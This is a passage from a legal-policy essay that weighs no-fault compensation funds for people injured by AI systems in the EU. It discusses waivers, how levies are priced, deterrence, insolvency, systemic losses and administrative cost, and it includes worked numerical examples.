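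A victim would file a claim and could appeal if the scheme rejected it. She would give up her right to sue if she accepted an award. Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not say which injuries should qualify, though they mention the common view that such schemes should cover only substantial losses. They also do not give the scheme a right to recover money from a wrongdoer.

In the EU, a court might treat the waiver as one of the limits on liability that the revised PLD prohibits. The victim could instead transfer her claim to the fund.

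Erdélyi and Erdélyi borrowed the waiver from Tracy Pearl, a legal scholar who designed a fund for people hurt by self-driving cars in the United States. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car because both benefit from the technology. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but members would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. The fund would fully compensate deaths and injuries but not property damage.

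Legal scholars have also proposed tying a European fund to the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems would pay into it, and distributors would pay on behalf of providers based outside the EU. The fund would cover physical and psychological injury whether or not the system was defective, and it could seek reimbursement from whoever was liable. It would cover the patient with the missed tumour but not the job applicant.

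### Which gaps would a fund fill?

The case for a fund is easiest to make when the liable company is insolvent. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) discusses start-ups that sell AI legal advice and could cause losses far larger than their assets. A pre-paid fund would still have money after such a company failed. But insolvency alone is a weak reason for a no-fault fund, since a guarantee fund or compulsory insurance would usually be enough.

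Cases where the cause is hard to trace are a better reason for a fund. Responsibility for an AI system is often split among a model developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the business using it. A fund can pay without working out which of them made the mistake. It would still have to determine whether AI caused the harm at all, and in the patient's case it would need medical experts to do that, just as a court would.

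A no-fault fund is poorly suited to discrimination claims. Hacker distinguishes systems that should not hurt anyone, such as autonomous vehicles, from systems that inevitably disadvantage some people, such as credit scoring. A fund could sensibly pay everyone injured by an autonomous vehicle, but before paying someone who was refused credit, it would have to decide whether the refusal was unlawful. For that it would need the evidence that the withdrawn directive would have made easier to obtain. Erdélyi and Erdélyi use a discriminatory lending system as one of their opening examples, but they do not explain how their scheme would decide such a claim.

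A fund could also pay for losses too large for one company, but only up to a limit. Suppose a faulty update makes a widely used diagnostic system miss tumours in 5,000 patients, who lose EUR 200,000 each. The total is EUR 1 billion, which could exhaust a fund that had budgeted for a few dozen claims a year. In 2020, Erdélyi and Erdélyi considered AI crises on that scale a remote possibility. That assumption is harder to accept now that thousands of businesses build on the same few models and can inherit the same flaw.

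Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points to nuclear power, where governments often have to cover losses above the limits of private insurance, but doubts that this precedent transfers easily to AI. Governments can justify supporting vaccines or renewable energy by their public benefits, and it's less obvious why taxpayers should cover the risks of a private AI product. A fund financed by an industry levy avoids that objection only until it runs out and needs public money.

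### Would companies become careless, and could anyone price the levy?

The main objection to a fund is that companies will take less care if somebody else compensates the people they hurt. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault insurance schemes have this effect. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that insurance settles who pays but can encourage carelessness unless liability still depends on how a company behaved.

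The obvious reply is to base the levy on risk. If two makers each have 10,000 delivery robots in use, and maker A's robots injure 30 people a year while maker B's injure 10, the fund pays out EUR 2.4 million a year at EUR 60,000 per injury. A flat levy would be EUR 120 per robot, whereas a levy based on each maker's record would be EUR 180 per robot for A and EUR 60 for B.

Suppose A could halve its injuries with a sensor costing EUR 50 per robot a year, saving the fund EUR 900,000. With the risk-based levy, A's contribution would fall by EUR 90 per robot, which is more than the sensor costs. With the flat levy, A would share the saving with B and its contribution would fall by only EUR 45 per robot, so A would lose EUR 5 per robot by making its robots safer.

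Such a calculation requires injury rates, which nobody has for a new kind of AI system. Tran argues that neither the probability nor the severity of AI harms can be estimated reliably. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest estimating what victims would win in court, but this method works worst in the cases where the fund matters most, because those victims would often win nothing. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also concede that advance payment may lead to overcharging when accidents are hard to predict.

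A levy can fund compensation for victims even if it is not priced accurately. The international fund for oil spills from tankers charges companies according to how much oil they receive by sea, and it can pay when the shipowner is not liable or cannot pay. An AI fund could likewise start with a charge per device or a share of sales, and adjust it as claims come in. Companies would then have weaker incentives to prevent harm in the early years, when they are still making many of their basic design choices.

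Allowing the fund to sue careless companies would restore some of the pressure on them to prevent harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that such recovery rights make no-fault schemes slower and more expensive, because someone has to investigate the cause. If the fund pays the victim first, she doesn't have to wait for the investigation, but the legal costs would remain.

The deterrence that could be lost is also easy to overestimate. A company has little reason to worry about liability beyond the value of its assets, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out, but it can't escape a levy it has already paid. Bertolini sees no evidence that the 1985 product liability rules made companies invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and reputation. However, few people claimed under those rules, so they are a poor test of what stronger liability would do.

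Cost may be a stronger argument for a fund than deterrence is against one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites estimates that about 50% of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% under the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries. At those rates, getting EUR 60,000 to the pedestrian would cost EUR 120,000 through the courts and about EUR 71,000 through a fund. European legal costs differ, and a programme that deals only with vaccines is simpler to run than one that must assess robots, scan readers and chatbots. A fund for a single sector, such as medical AI, would be most likely to come close to EUR 71,000.
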